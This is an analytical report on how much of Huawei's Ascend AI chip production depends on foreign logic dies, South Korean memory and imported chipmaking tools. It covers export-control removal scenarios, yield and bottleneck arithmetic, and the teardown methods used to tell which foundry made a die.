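# How much of China's AI chip output depends on foreign-made dies and imported chipmaking tools

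## How an Ascend chip is made and where foreign inputs enter

Ascend is Huawei's line of data-centre chips for training and running AI models, the same work that Nvidia's processors do. Huawei has the largest share of China's market among Chinese chip designers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026.

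Such figures do not quite measure what China can manufacture on its own. Huawei designs the Ascend in China, but much of the silicon inside the 2025 chips came from Taiwan and South Korea, and the Chinese factories that make the rest run on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. For that reason, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the Ascend "a global chip". How much of the current output would remain without foreign inputs depends on which inputs are removed, and they enter at different stages of manufacture.

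### From design to finished package

"Chip" can mean either a die or a package, and estimates go wrong when they mix the two. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a processed wafer. A package is the finished product, in which one or more logic dies (the ones that compute) sit next to memory. The "units" in shipment figures are packages. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so a million units require two million logic dies and eight million memory stacks, not counting any lost in production.

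Work on a 910C starts at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, which draws the circuit as a set of patterns, one for each layer. A foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design, then forms those patterns in silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry and far ahead of any Chinese one. SMIC, in Shanghai, is the largest in China. Huawei is building its own factories, but in September 2025 it still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume production, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

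The foundry begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects one layer's pattern onto it. It then etches away the material that the resist leaves exposed, cleans and measures the result, and repeats the process for the next layer. Completing all the layers takes months. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend that contains it, so some of the chips shipped in any year come from wafers started the year before.

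Lithography, the projection step, limits how fine the circuit can be. It is done by machines called scanners. For the finest patterns, Chinese fabs use immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, nearly all of them from the Dutch company ASML. These project light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a lens and a thin film of water, which lets the lens focus finer detail than air would. One exposure cannot print parallel lines whose centres are much less than 80 nanometres apart, and the chips in question need roughly half that spacing. Fabs therefore use multipatterning, which splits a dense layer into coarser patterns and builds it up over several rounds of printing, deposition and etching. Every extra round takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. Newer scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and can print many of these layers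 in a single exposure, but export controls keep them out of China.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. SMIC makes AI chips on a 7nm-class process, in variants it calls N+2 and N+3. "7nm" is a label that no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor, so the number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI gives 113 million for N+3, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei executive Eric Xu told customers that the Chinese mainland would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time", and he repeated the point in a keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025).

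Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply with die size because defects scatter fairly evenly over the wafer and a bigger die catches more of them. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI calculates that if a 137 mm² Kirin die, used in Huawei's phone processors, yields 70%, an 800 mm² die with the same defect density yields 12%. The same formula gives about 18% for a 665 mm² die, roughly the size of those in the 910C, and about 35% for a 400 mm² die, roughly the size of those in its successor, the Ascend 950. None of these is a measured yield at SMIC. The model also tends to underestimate the share of usable dies because it assumes every defect is fatal, while designers can often switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. Smaller dies still have higher yields, which is probably why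 Huawei switched to them.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a different set of companies makes by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. Two of the three big producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. At the start of 2026, China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, was making too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Epoch AI regards HBM as the main constraint on Huawei's production in 2026, as Patel and colleagues predicted the year before. Counting only logic dies therefore tends to overstate how many chips Huawei can finish.

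In the last step, a packaging firm mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between them. China is strong in packaging, and foreign chip companies have sent this kind of work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. But some packages fail, which can waste working dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages work. At that rate, each finished 910C requires an average of 2.5 logic dies and ten memory stacks, instead of two and eight.

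Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that a stockpile of more than two million TSMC dies is "enough dies to make 1 million Ascend 910C units". That estimate divides the number of dies by two, because each 910C uses two, but doesn't account for packaging losses. With a packaging yield of 80%, two million dies would make 800,000 units.

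### The Ascend line

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019. Four later products account for nearly all the output in dispute.

| Chip | Logic dies in a package | Memory | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | one | 64 GB of HBM | most of 2024's shipments |
| Ascend 910C | two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM | most of 2025's shipments |
| Ascend 950PR | two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB of a cheaper, slower memory | launched in March 2026 |
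| Ascend 950DT | two, about 400 mm² each | up to 144 GB of HBM | planned for late 2026 |

The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025). Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calls this two-die chip the "Ascend 910", which was also the name of the 2019 chip with a single computing die. Anyone who converts chip counts into die counts by name alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

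Huawei also reports its sales in supernodes, large systems that work as a single computer. The 910C version holds up to 384 packages. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of them. A year later the company's count was above 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If full, 1,000 supernodes contain 384,000 packages, with 768,000 logic dies and about 3.1 million HBM stacks.

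The 950 uses a different mix of foreign inputs from the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950's on its N+3 process. The 950's two variants, the PR and the DT, share a die design but use different memory. The PR is for the early stage of answering a query, when the chip reads the prompt and computing power matters more than memory speed. The DT is for generating the answer and for training models, which need faster memory. Xu described both memories as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the PR, because its bandwidth is only half the 910C's and a purported image of the package shows the memory too far from the logic dies. The image may not be genuine, but the bandwidth figure comes from Huawei, and it does look more like that of LPDDR, an ordinary low-power memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. If the PR does use LPDDR,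 the HBM shortage doesn't limit its production.

Some have doubted whether SMIC can make these dies in useful numbers. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, accepted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 works for a phone processor but expected low yields on much larger AI dies. That processor, the Kirin 9030, measures about 140 mm² according to SemiAnalysis, roughly a third of one 950 die. Huawei put the 950PR on the market the same month TechInsights published this, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*. The first cluster of 950DTs began work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The chips therefore exist, but their launch tells us little about how many wafers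 SMIC has to process for each good die.

### Where the dependence lies

The foreign inputs to an Ascend chip are finished components that Huawei holds in stock, machines in Chinese fabs, and the parts, service and materials that keep those machines running.

The stocks consist of logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, and teardowns of the 910C have found both. They are the easiest input to reason about because they are finite. Once they run out, output falls to whatever other sources can supply. In response to the teardown, TSMC said that the die was of a kind already analysed in October 2024 and that it had since stopped producing and selling these chips, according to Notebookcheck. If so, the die stockpile is not being refilled. It is less clear whether this is true of HBM, because smugglers have brought some in since the controls began.

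Ascend production depends much more broadly on foreign machines than on foreign components. Patel and colleagues put the American, Dutch and Japanese equipment behind the Ascend at tens of billions of dollars. Unlike a TSMC die, an SMIC die is domestic, but SMIC uses foreign machines at many steps in making it, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. Chinese memory also depends on foreign machines. To make HBM, CXMT has to cut vertical channels through its memory dies for the wiring, and Patel and colleagues point out that it can still buy leading equipment for this from Japanese suppliers. When Huawei replaces a Korean HBM stack with a Chinese one, it therefore relies less on a stockpile and more on imported machines.

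Fabs use up photoresist and other chemicals every day, and their machines need replacement parts and, for the more complicated tools, specialist engineers. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC and CXMT were still getting large volumes of foreign chemicals and materials in 2025, including some that only one company in the world makes. This dependence is the least visible of the three and the hardest to measure. A fab that lost its suppliers would still have its scanners and could run for a time on spare parts and stored chemicals, so output would probably decline over months or years rather than stop at once.

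Counting the foreign parts inside an Ascend package would miss some foreign help. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make the network switches and central processors that surround the Ascends in its supernodes, though they do not present this as a teardown result. If they are right, SMIC can make Ascend dies on wafers it would otherwise have needed for those other chips.

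### The controls behind the stockpiles

- 17 August 2020: the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. An order of May 2019 had already restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei; the new rule also caught foreign foundries that use American tools. Wallstreetcn's *华为AI芯片来时的路*, a Chinese history of the Ascend programme, treats the two dates as the turning points.
- 7 October 2022: the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and barred Americans from helping to run advanced fabs there. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls of their own in 2023.
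- 2 December 2024: the United States announced controls on HBM, with full compliance due on 31 December.

Huawei built its stockpile of TSMC dies by ordering through other companies after the 2020 cut-off, in breach of it. Patel and colleagues name one of these companies, Sophgo, and put its purchases at about $500 million. Most of the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was imported legally, before export controls on it took effect. American officials and the press had talked about HBM controls for months, and Patel and colleagues calculate that more than half of the stacks Samsung has supplied directly to China went there in the few weeks between the announcement of the controls and the deadline.

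Chinese fabs bought machines in much the same way. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its export controls and leaves their governments to impose similar ones. Those governments often do so six months later or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese fabs can order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the American blacklist, but as of September 2025 it had not been. Some of the machines in China are therefore not yet in use, so capacity can keep growing for a while after imports stop.

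## Deciding what to remove before counting

China's official test of a chip's origin is where its wafer was fabricated. The state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members this in April 2025, during the tariff war with the United States, as Chen reported in *Chip war*. The notice covers both packaged and unpackaged chips, according to Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*. By this test, an SMIC die is Chinese even though SMIC printed it with a Dutch scanner, and a TSMC die stays Taiwanese after a Chinese firm packages it. The test is less useful for a package that combines SMIC logic with Korean memory.

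Estimates of China's domestic AI chip capacity depend on which foreign inputs are removed. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips with every input in place, about 990,000 without foreign memory, and 240,000 if only chips with Chinese HBM count. All three figures assume that imported chipmaking tools keep running.

### Six removal scenarios

A removal scenario takes away one foreign input starting on a stated date and leaves everything else in place. The input can be a stock (a fixed quantity already in China) or a flow (something that keeps arriving). Output falls almost at once if Huawei loses a stock it is drawing on, but the loss of a flow may have no visible effect until fabs have used up what they stored.

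| Removal scenario | Stock or flow | When output would respond | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign logic dies | stock | within months | forecaster of Chinese compute |
| No foreign memory | mostly stock, plus a smuggled flow | within months | forecaster; export-control analyst |
| No new imported tools | flow | after fabs install the machines they have stored, possibly years | export-control analyst; long-range forecaster |
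| No parts or service for installed tools | flow | over months or years, as machines fail | export-control analyst; arms-control-style inspector |
| No imported tools at all | stock and flow | at once | inspector; anyone asking about full self-sufficiency |
| No imported components inside Chinese-made tools | flow | slowest, because toolmakers feel it before fabs do | export-control analyst; long-range forecaster |

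The **no foreign logic dies** case removes the die stockpile and assumes that nothing replaces it. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that foundries and packaging firms make on advanced chips. That is one reason to treat TSMC dies as a fixed stock, though supply would resume if another shell company got orders through.

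The **no foreign memory** scenario removes both the Korean HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled and whatever smugglers still bring in. To estimate what better enforcement would achieve, an analyst should remove only the smuggled part, since no new rule can recover memory already stockpiled in China.

**No new imported tools** would stop a large flow of equipment into China. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. But Chinese fabs have bought well ahead. Dexter (2026) reports in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have bought enough ASML scanners for three years, and Gerke, in *China hortet ASML-Technik*, likewise reports enough machines for several years of expansion. Output in this scenario would stop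 growing, perhaps not until the end of the decade, but it wouldn't fall. The stored scanners help only if the fab also has enough of the other machines on the line.

**No parts or service for installed tools** is a separate decision from banning sales and needs its own estimate. A sales ban would leave installed scanners running, but a servicing ban could reduce the number in use. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report that recommends a servicing ban. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China. The Senate's version would also cut off servicing, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography.

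How far output would fall depends on who takes over servicing the machines. @lithos_graphein expects a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, to do it and to learn from the machines in the process. The scenario therefore removes only foreign parts and foreign engineers, and keeps Chinese substitutes. The main difficulty is estimating how good those substitutes are.

The **no imported tools at all** case also removes the imported machines already installed in China. No export control could do this, but it is the literal meaning of "fully indigenous". A wafer has to pass through every production step, so a fab without scanners makes nothing, however many Chinese etching machines it has. In this case, China's output of 7nm-class dies today would probably be close to zero.

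That may change. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) covered a report that China has developed its own DUV machines, but @lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early for Chinese immersion scanners that match the restricted ones.

**No imported components inside Chinese-made tools** removes the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. Patel and colleagues give the example of VAT Group, a Swiss supplier that can still ship critical chambers to China despite export controls. On its own, this removal would barely reduce the current year's chip output. It matters much more when combined with "no new imported tools", because Chinese machines would then be the only way to add capacity. The American Enterprise Institute worries that Chinese firms could get around a ban on whole scanners by buying the components separately, although it thinks assembling them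 would be much harder than buying a finished machine.

All six scenarios leave some foreign help in place. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists design software, licensed circuit blocks, materials and know-how among the inputs to an AI chip. A fab that lost its Japanese photoresist might stop well before its scanners wore out. Removing photoresist as well would be a seventh scenario and should be labeled as one.

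### The same fab, three different questions

An export-control analyst needs the difference between output with a measure and output without it. The baseline has to include everything the measure would leave alone, including stockpiles and smuggling. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year. We can't tell what that number implies about the controls without knowing which foreign inputs he was counting.

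A forecaster of Chinese compute wants the most likely total, regardless of origin. A TSMC die counts the same as an SMIC die in next year's total, but the distinction starts to matter in the year the TSMC dies run out.

Under an international agreement to limit AI computing power, an inspector would have the harder job of working out how much an undeclared Chinese fab could add. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that fabs have the capacity their owners claim, and describes a covert chip supply chain as very difficult to build. If inspectors could account for every imported scanner, an undeclared fab would have to run on Chinese machines, and the relevant scenario would be "no imported tools at all". If some scanners were missing from the inventory, the relevant scenario would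 be "no parts or service for installed tools", since a hidden fab could hardly request service from ASML without revealing itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not rule out computing facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner was actively concealing them. At the conversion rate analysts use for the Ascend 910C, 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 130,000 packages, which contain 260,000 logic dies and just over a million HBM stacks. An inspector could therefore look for the missing memory as well as the missing logic dies.

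### The smallest supply sets the output

Epoch AI divides the supply chain for AI chips into logic wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. A finished chip needs all three, so output follows the scarcest:

**packages = the smallest of (logic supply, memory supply, packaging capacity)**

Each term has to be measured in packages, after subtracting packaging losses. The formula also applies to only one chip model at a time, because memory isn't interchangeable. Most of Huawei's stockpiled HBM comes in 16 GB stacks, while the version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needs 24 GB stacks. Leftover Korean memory can go into more 910Cs but can't relieve a memory shortage for the 950DT.

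In an invented example, Huawei has enough logic dies in one year for 1.0 million packages, enough memory for 0.7 million, and ample packaging capacity. The logic dies are 40% foreign and the memory is 60% foreign.

| What is removed | Logic supply (millions) | Memory supply (millions) | Output (millions) | Loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Foreign logic | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
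| Foreign memory | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The separate losses add up to 0.52 million, but removing both foreign logic dies and foreign memory reduces output by only 0.42 million. Without foreign memory, Huawei has more logic dies than it can use, so losing the foreign ones doesn't reduce output further. Whenever one removal affects only logic and the other only memory, the joint loss equals the larger of the two separate losses.

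Two removals that affect the same supply can instead reduce output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the foreign logic in the example comes from two suppliers, each providing enough for 0.2 million packages. Losing either one leaves enough logic for 0.8 million packages, but memory still limits output to 0.7 million. Losing both cuts output to 0.6 million. An analyst who tested the suppliers one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affected output.

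The foreign share of an input can differ from the share of output that depends on it. In the example, 40% of the logic is foreign, but removing it reduces output by only 14% because there was spare logic. Memory is the scarce input, so removing the foreign 60% reduces output by the full 60%.

The gap between the terms can be very large. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 300,000 Ascends for 2026 without new foreign memory, and more than five million if there were enough memory for every logic die. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the scarcest input through 2028, and says its figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

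### Units, years and companies

Dies are the right unit for judging a fab, and packages for judging what Huawei can sell. Mixing them is probably the most common error in this subject, and it's easy to make even with correct numbers. The American Enterprise Institute compares China's scanners with Huawei's reported shipments of 800,000 accelerators in 2025, then with the company's target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. At two dies to a package, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 accelerators, so the target implies no growth over 2025 even though the figure is twice as large.

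Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for the large differences in computing power between chips. The usual method divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the Nvidia H100, or compares 16-bit speeds for chips such as the 910C that lack an 8-bit mode. A 910C equals about 0.77 H100s and an Ascend 950 about 0.5. Huawei could therefore replace 910Cs with 950s and ship 50% more packages without supplying more computing power by this measure.

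H100-equivalents leave out memory, networking and software. The omission matters most for inference (answering users' queries), which often depends on memory speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia's H20, a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory, scores poorly on this measure but is arguably better than the H100 at inference. The choice of measure also changes the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, but only 71 times the memory bandwidth.

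China's chip count can also rise while its share of the world's computing power falls. In a scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei goes from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, but its computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% because Nvidia's output grows faster.

The period matters because a stock of foreign dies can raise a year's output without raising the rate that China can sustain. Suppose Huawei holds enough foreign dies for 0.6 million packages, and SMIC supplies enough for another 0.3 million a year. Huawei could finish 0.6 million packages a year for two years, then only 0.3 million a year. Someone who took the first year's output as Huawei's annual capacity would predict 3.0 million packages over five years, but the total would be 2.1 million.

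Some published accounts treat output that relied on stockpiled dies as recurring annual capacity. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* says Huawei has foundry capacity for 805,000 units "annually through TSMC" and SMIC, while noting that the TSMC part came from stockpiling. The number was a forecast of one year's shipments. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* handles this better, warning that such totals are misleading because output in 2024 and 2025 includes chips made with TSMC dies.

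The figure in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* matches the output from a stockpile of two million TSMC dies at the 75% packaging yield the article quotes. If the figure was calculated this way, it is the total number of chips Huawei can make from that stockpile, not its annual output.

An estimate should also state the removal date, for the same reason. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpiled HBM during 2026, so removing that stock at the start of January 2026 would greatly reduce chip output, but doing so a year later would have no effect.

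Analysts often quote a fab's capacity at the end of the year, which overstates the year's output if production was growing. Epoch AI corrects for this and for the five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. Together, these corrections cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Finally, an estimate may cover only Huawei or every Chinese designer. In ChinaTalk's count of "homegrown" chips sold to date, Huawei accounts for about half of the packages but 77% of the H100-equivalents, since most of its rivals' chips are weaker. The count includes all Ascends without separating those that contain TSMC dies, so it measures the output of Chinese designers rather than Chinese fabs.

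Adding up separate forecasts for each company can also count the same wafers twice. Cambricon, a Chinese designer that aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, relies on SMIC, as Huawei does. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that a bigger share for Cambricon would force SMIC to rebalance its commitments to other customers. Separate forecasts can double-count memory too. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more. Such a shift would lower Huawei's output without changing China's total supply.

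## Finding out who fabricated a die

To remove TSMC's dies from an estimate, an analyst has to know how many Ascend chips contain them, but Huawei doesn't disclose which foundry made a given chip. Most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns, in which a lab buys a chip, takes it apart and compares it with chips of known origin. TechInsights, the Canadian firm behind the best-known Ascend teardowns, sells its detailed results to subscribers, so the public usually sees its conclusions but not its measurements.

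### From package to transistor

A lab can start with X-rays, which show how many dies a package contains before anyone opens it. To learn more, the lab has to expose the silicon, which normally ruins the chip. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card for its 2024 teardown and ground down the processor.

Many dies carry small markings. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, for example, covers a die marked WH231203, from a package marked Hi36C0-GFCV110. Such markings help a lab tell whether two packages contain the same design, but they are weak evidence of which foundry made the die, because the designer chooses them. They are better evidence of the manufacturer on memory dies, since the big memory makers fabricate their own.

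Die size is easy to measure but can mislead about who made a die, because it depends on the design as well as the process. The computing die of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, measures 456 mm², while the 910B's measures 666 mm² despite having fewer cores. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* assumed that SMIC had made the 910B and gave a less dense SMIC process as the most likely reason for the larger die. TechInsights later found a TSMC die in a 910B. Huawei had changed both the design and the process between the two chips.

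Better evidence comes from inside the die. The lab strips the die layer by layer and photographs the layers to locate the processor cores and memory blocks. It then cuts thin slices through chosen blocks to examine under an electron microscope. A standard TechInsights report, such as *Samsung Exynos Octa 9820 Application Processor Samsung 8LPP ACMOS Essentials*, contains package X-rays, die photographs, cross-sections through logic and memory, and a summary of the critical dimensions.

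Those dimensions identify the process because the foundry sets most of them, and they are the same in every customer's chip. The most useful are pitches, the distances between neighbouring features of the same kind. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* lists the pitch of the fins (the silicon ridges that carry current through a transistor), of the gates that switch the current, and of the wires on each level above the transistors.

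In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compared measurements of a Huawei phone processor with those of a cheap MediaTek one made on N6, a TSMC process of the same class. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Dimension, in nanometres | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
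| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of a layout | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Wire pitch, lowest level (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Wire pitch, next level (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Wire pitch, level above that (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |

To identify who fabricated a die, a lab needs to match several dimensions, along with structural details such as where the electrical contact meets the gate. Gate pitch alone can't distinguish SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6, and M0 can't distinguish SMIC's N+2 from N6. M1 distinguishes N6 from both SMIC processes, because SMIC fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. But the three-to-two ratio doesn't prove that SMIC made a die, because TSMC also used it on N7+, the process behind the original Ascend 910.

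The measurements also have errors. Ahmad and Wagner measured M2 on the TSMC chip at about 43 nanometres instead of 40, probably because the wires were sparse where they cut. An error of that size could hide the 2-nanometre difference between N+2 and N6 at M2, but not the 15-nanometre difference at M1. A cut can also land in the wrong place. One of their cuts, meant for graphics logic, showed a strange arrangement of fins, and they found by chemical analysis that they had cut into the neighbouring memory block.

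### What the Ascend teardowns found

TechInsights released its analysis of the Ascend 910B on 9 October 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). A source quoted in The Japan Times (2024) said that TechInsights had told TSMC beforehand and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. The public evidence was thin. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on anonymous sources describing an unpublished report, and gave the number of accelerators TechInsights had taken apart only as "at least one".

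Until then, outsiders had assumed that SMIC made the 910B. heise online gave three possible explanations: Huawei was using chips it had bought before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still making chips for it directly or through other companies, or SMIC had copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. If the copy was near-perfect, TechInsights could have named the wrong foundry.

TechInsights had a 910C by August 2025. That October, it announced that it had found TSMC logic dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. One sample contained Samsung memory and another contained SK Hynix memory, according to Bloomberg's full report. Both companies denied doing business with Huawei, and it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory.

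TSMC replied that these appeared to be the dies analysed in October 2024, not recent ones, and that it had since stopped making them. It also said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

This reply makes the identification much more certain. TSMC knows its own products better than any outside lab, and it had good reason to dispute the finding if SMIC had made a copy. The reply also implies that TSMC was still making the die until about October 2024, so old stock from 2020 can't be the main explanation. The remaining explanation is that orders were placed through other companies, which fits what Patel and colleagues reported about Sophgo.

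TSMC's claim that the dies are not recent is harder to check. Dies of the same design look alike whether they were made in 2023 or 2025, so the claim rests on TSMC's records. TSMC also had an interest in denying a new breach. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but they could not verify it.

### The Kirin 9030 as a check on the method

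Labs do not trace every advanced Huawei chip to TSMC, which makes the Ascend results more convincing. When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 phones, observers disagreed about whether the processor used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question with structural and dimensional measurements, which showed that the process was a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and clearly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

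Ahmad and Wagner, working in a separate lab at SemiAnalysis, also identified the process as N+3. Both labs had good reason to expect an SMIC chip, which could have biased their identifications. But that expectation can't explain why the pattern of dimensions in their cross-sections differs from that of TSMC's N6, especially at the M0 and M1 metal layers.

The Kirin 9000S, an older phone chip, is a closer match for the 910C because SMIC made it on the earlier N+2 process. TechInsights had clearly attributed that chip to SMIC too, according to heise online. So the lab had already recognised SMIC's 7nm-class work when it concluded that TSMC made the Ascend dies.

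### How far a few samples go

Finding a TSMC die in one Ascend proves that Huawei used TSMC dies, but doesn't show how many Ascends contain them. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. They didn't say how many chips had been obtained.

Suppose a lab draws *n* units at random from all those produced and finds TSMC dies in every one. If a share *p* of all units contains other dies, the chance of missing them every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

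**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Random samples, all TSMC | Share of units that could still be otherwise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

With five samples, anywhere from zero to 45% of units could still contain dies from elsewhere. The "multiple samples" of the 910C could mean as few as two, in which case the upper limit would be 78%. Each 910C should count as one sample even though it has two logic dies, because both probably came from the same batch.

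Real samples are less informative than the table suggests because nobody draws them at random. Labs buy what they can find, and several cards from one reseller may have been made in the same week. Timing matters even more. TechInsights had its first 910C by August 2025, so it could not learn anything from that unit about chips Huawei finished later in the year. If Huawei used TSMC dies in the first half of a year and SMIC dies in the second, a lab that bought ten units in June would find ten TSMC chips. The formula would then put the share of other dies at no more than 26%, when SMIC dies actually made up half the year's total.

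Samples could also miss SMIC dies if Huawei reserved them for certain customers, such as state bodies whose hardware rarely reaches resellers. There's no public evidence that it does this, but a larger sample from the open market wouldn't rule it out.

Teardowns are also a poor way to date chips. Ahmad and Wagner found a memory package in a Kirin 9030 with a date code for week 45 of 2025, so Huawei can't have finished that processor package before November. The code doesn't date the logic die underneath, which may have spent months or years in storage. In late 2023 Huawei launched a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with processors that TSMC had made in 2020, according to heise online. A TSMC die in a new Ascend is therefore weak evidence that TSMC is still supplying Huawei. We would also learn little about SMIC's current output from finding one of its dies in an old Ascend.

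### Evidence from outside the lab

Purchase and shipment records can establish the maximum number of chips that could contain a foundry's dies, which sampling can't do. If TSMC delivered a known number of dies through Sophgo, any Ascends beyond the number those dies could supply must contain dies from another source. Patel and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to include both TSMC and SMIC dies in their September 2025 estimate of that year's production, although every sample they had reported in April was TSMC's. The two findings are compatible, especially if SMIC's share rose during the year. But the SMIC part of the 910C estimate comes from a production model, and no published teardown confirms it.

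Analysts have had to infer who fabricated the Ascend 950's dies. Epoch AI takes the switch to smaller dies as a sign that Huawei was designing for SMIC's lower yields. That is plausible, but a designer can change die size for other reasons.

The stronger argument is that nobody can turn a stockpiled 910-series die into a 950 die. The 950 needs new wafers, and if TSMC no longer supplies Huawei, those wafers almost certainly come from China.

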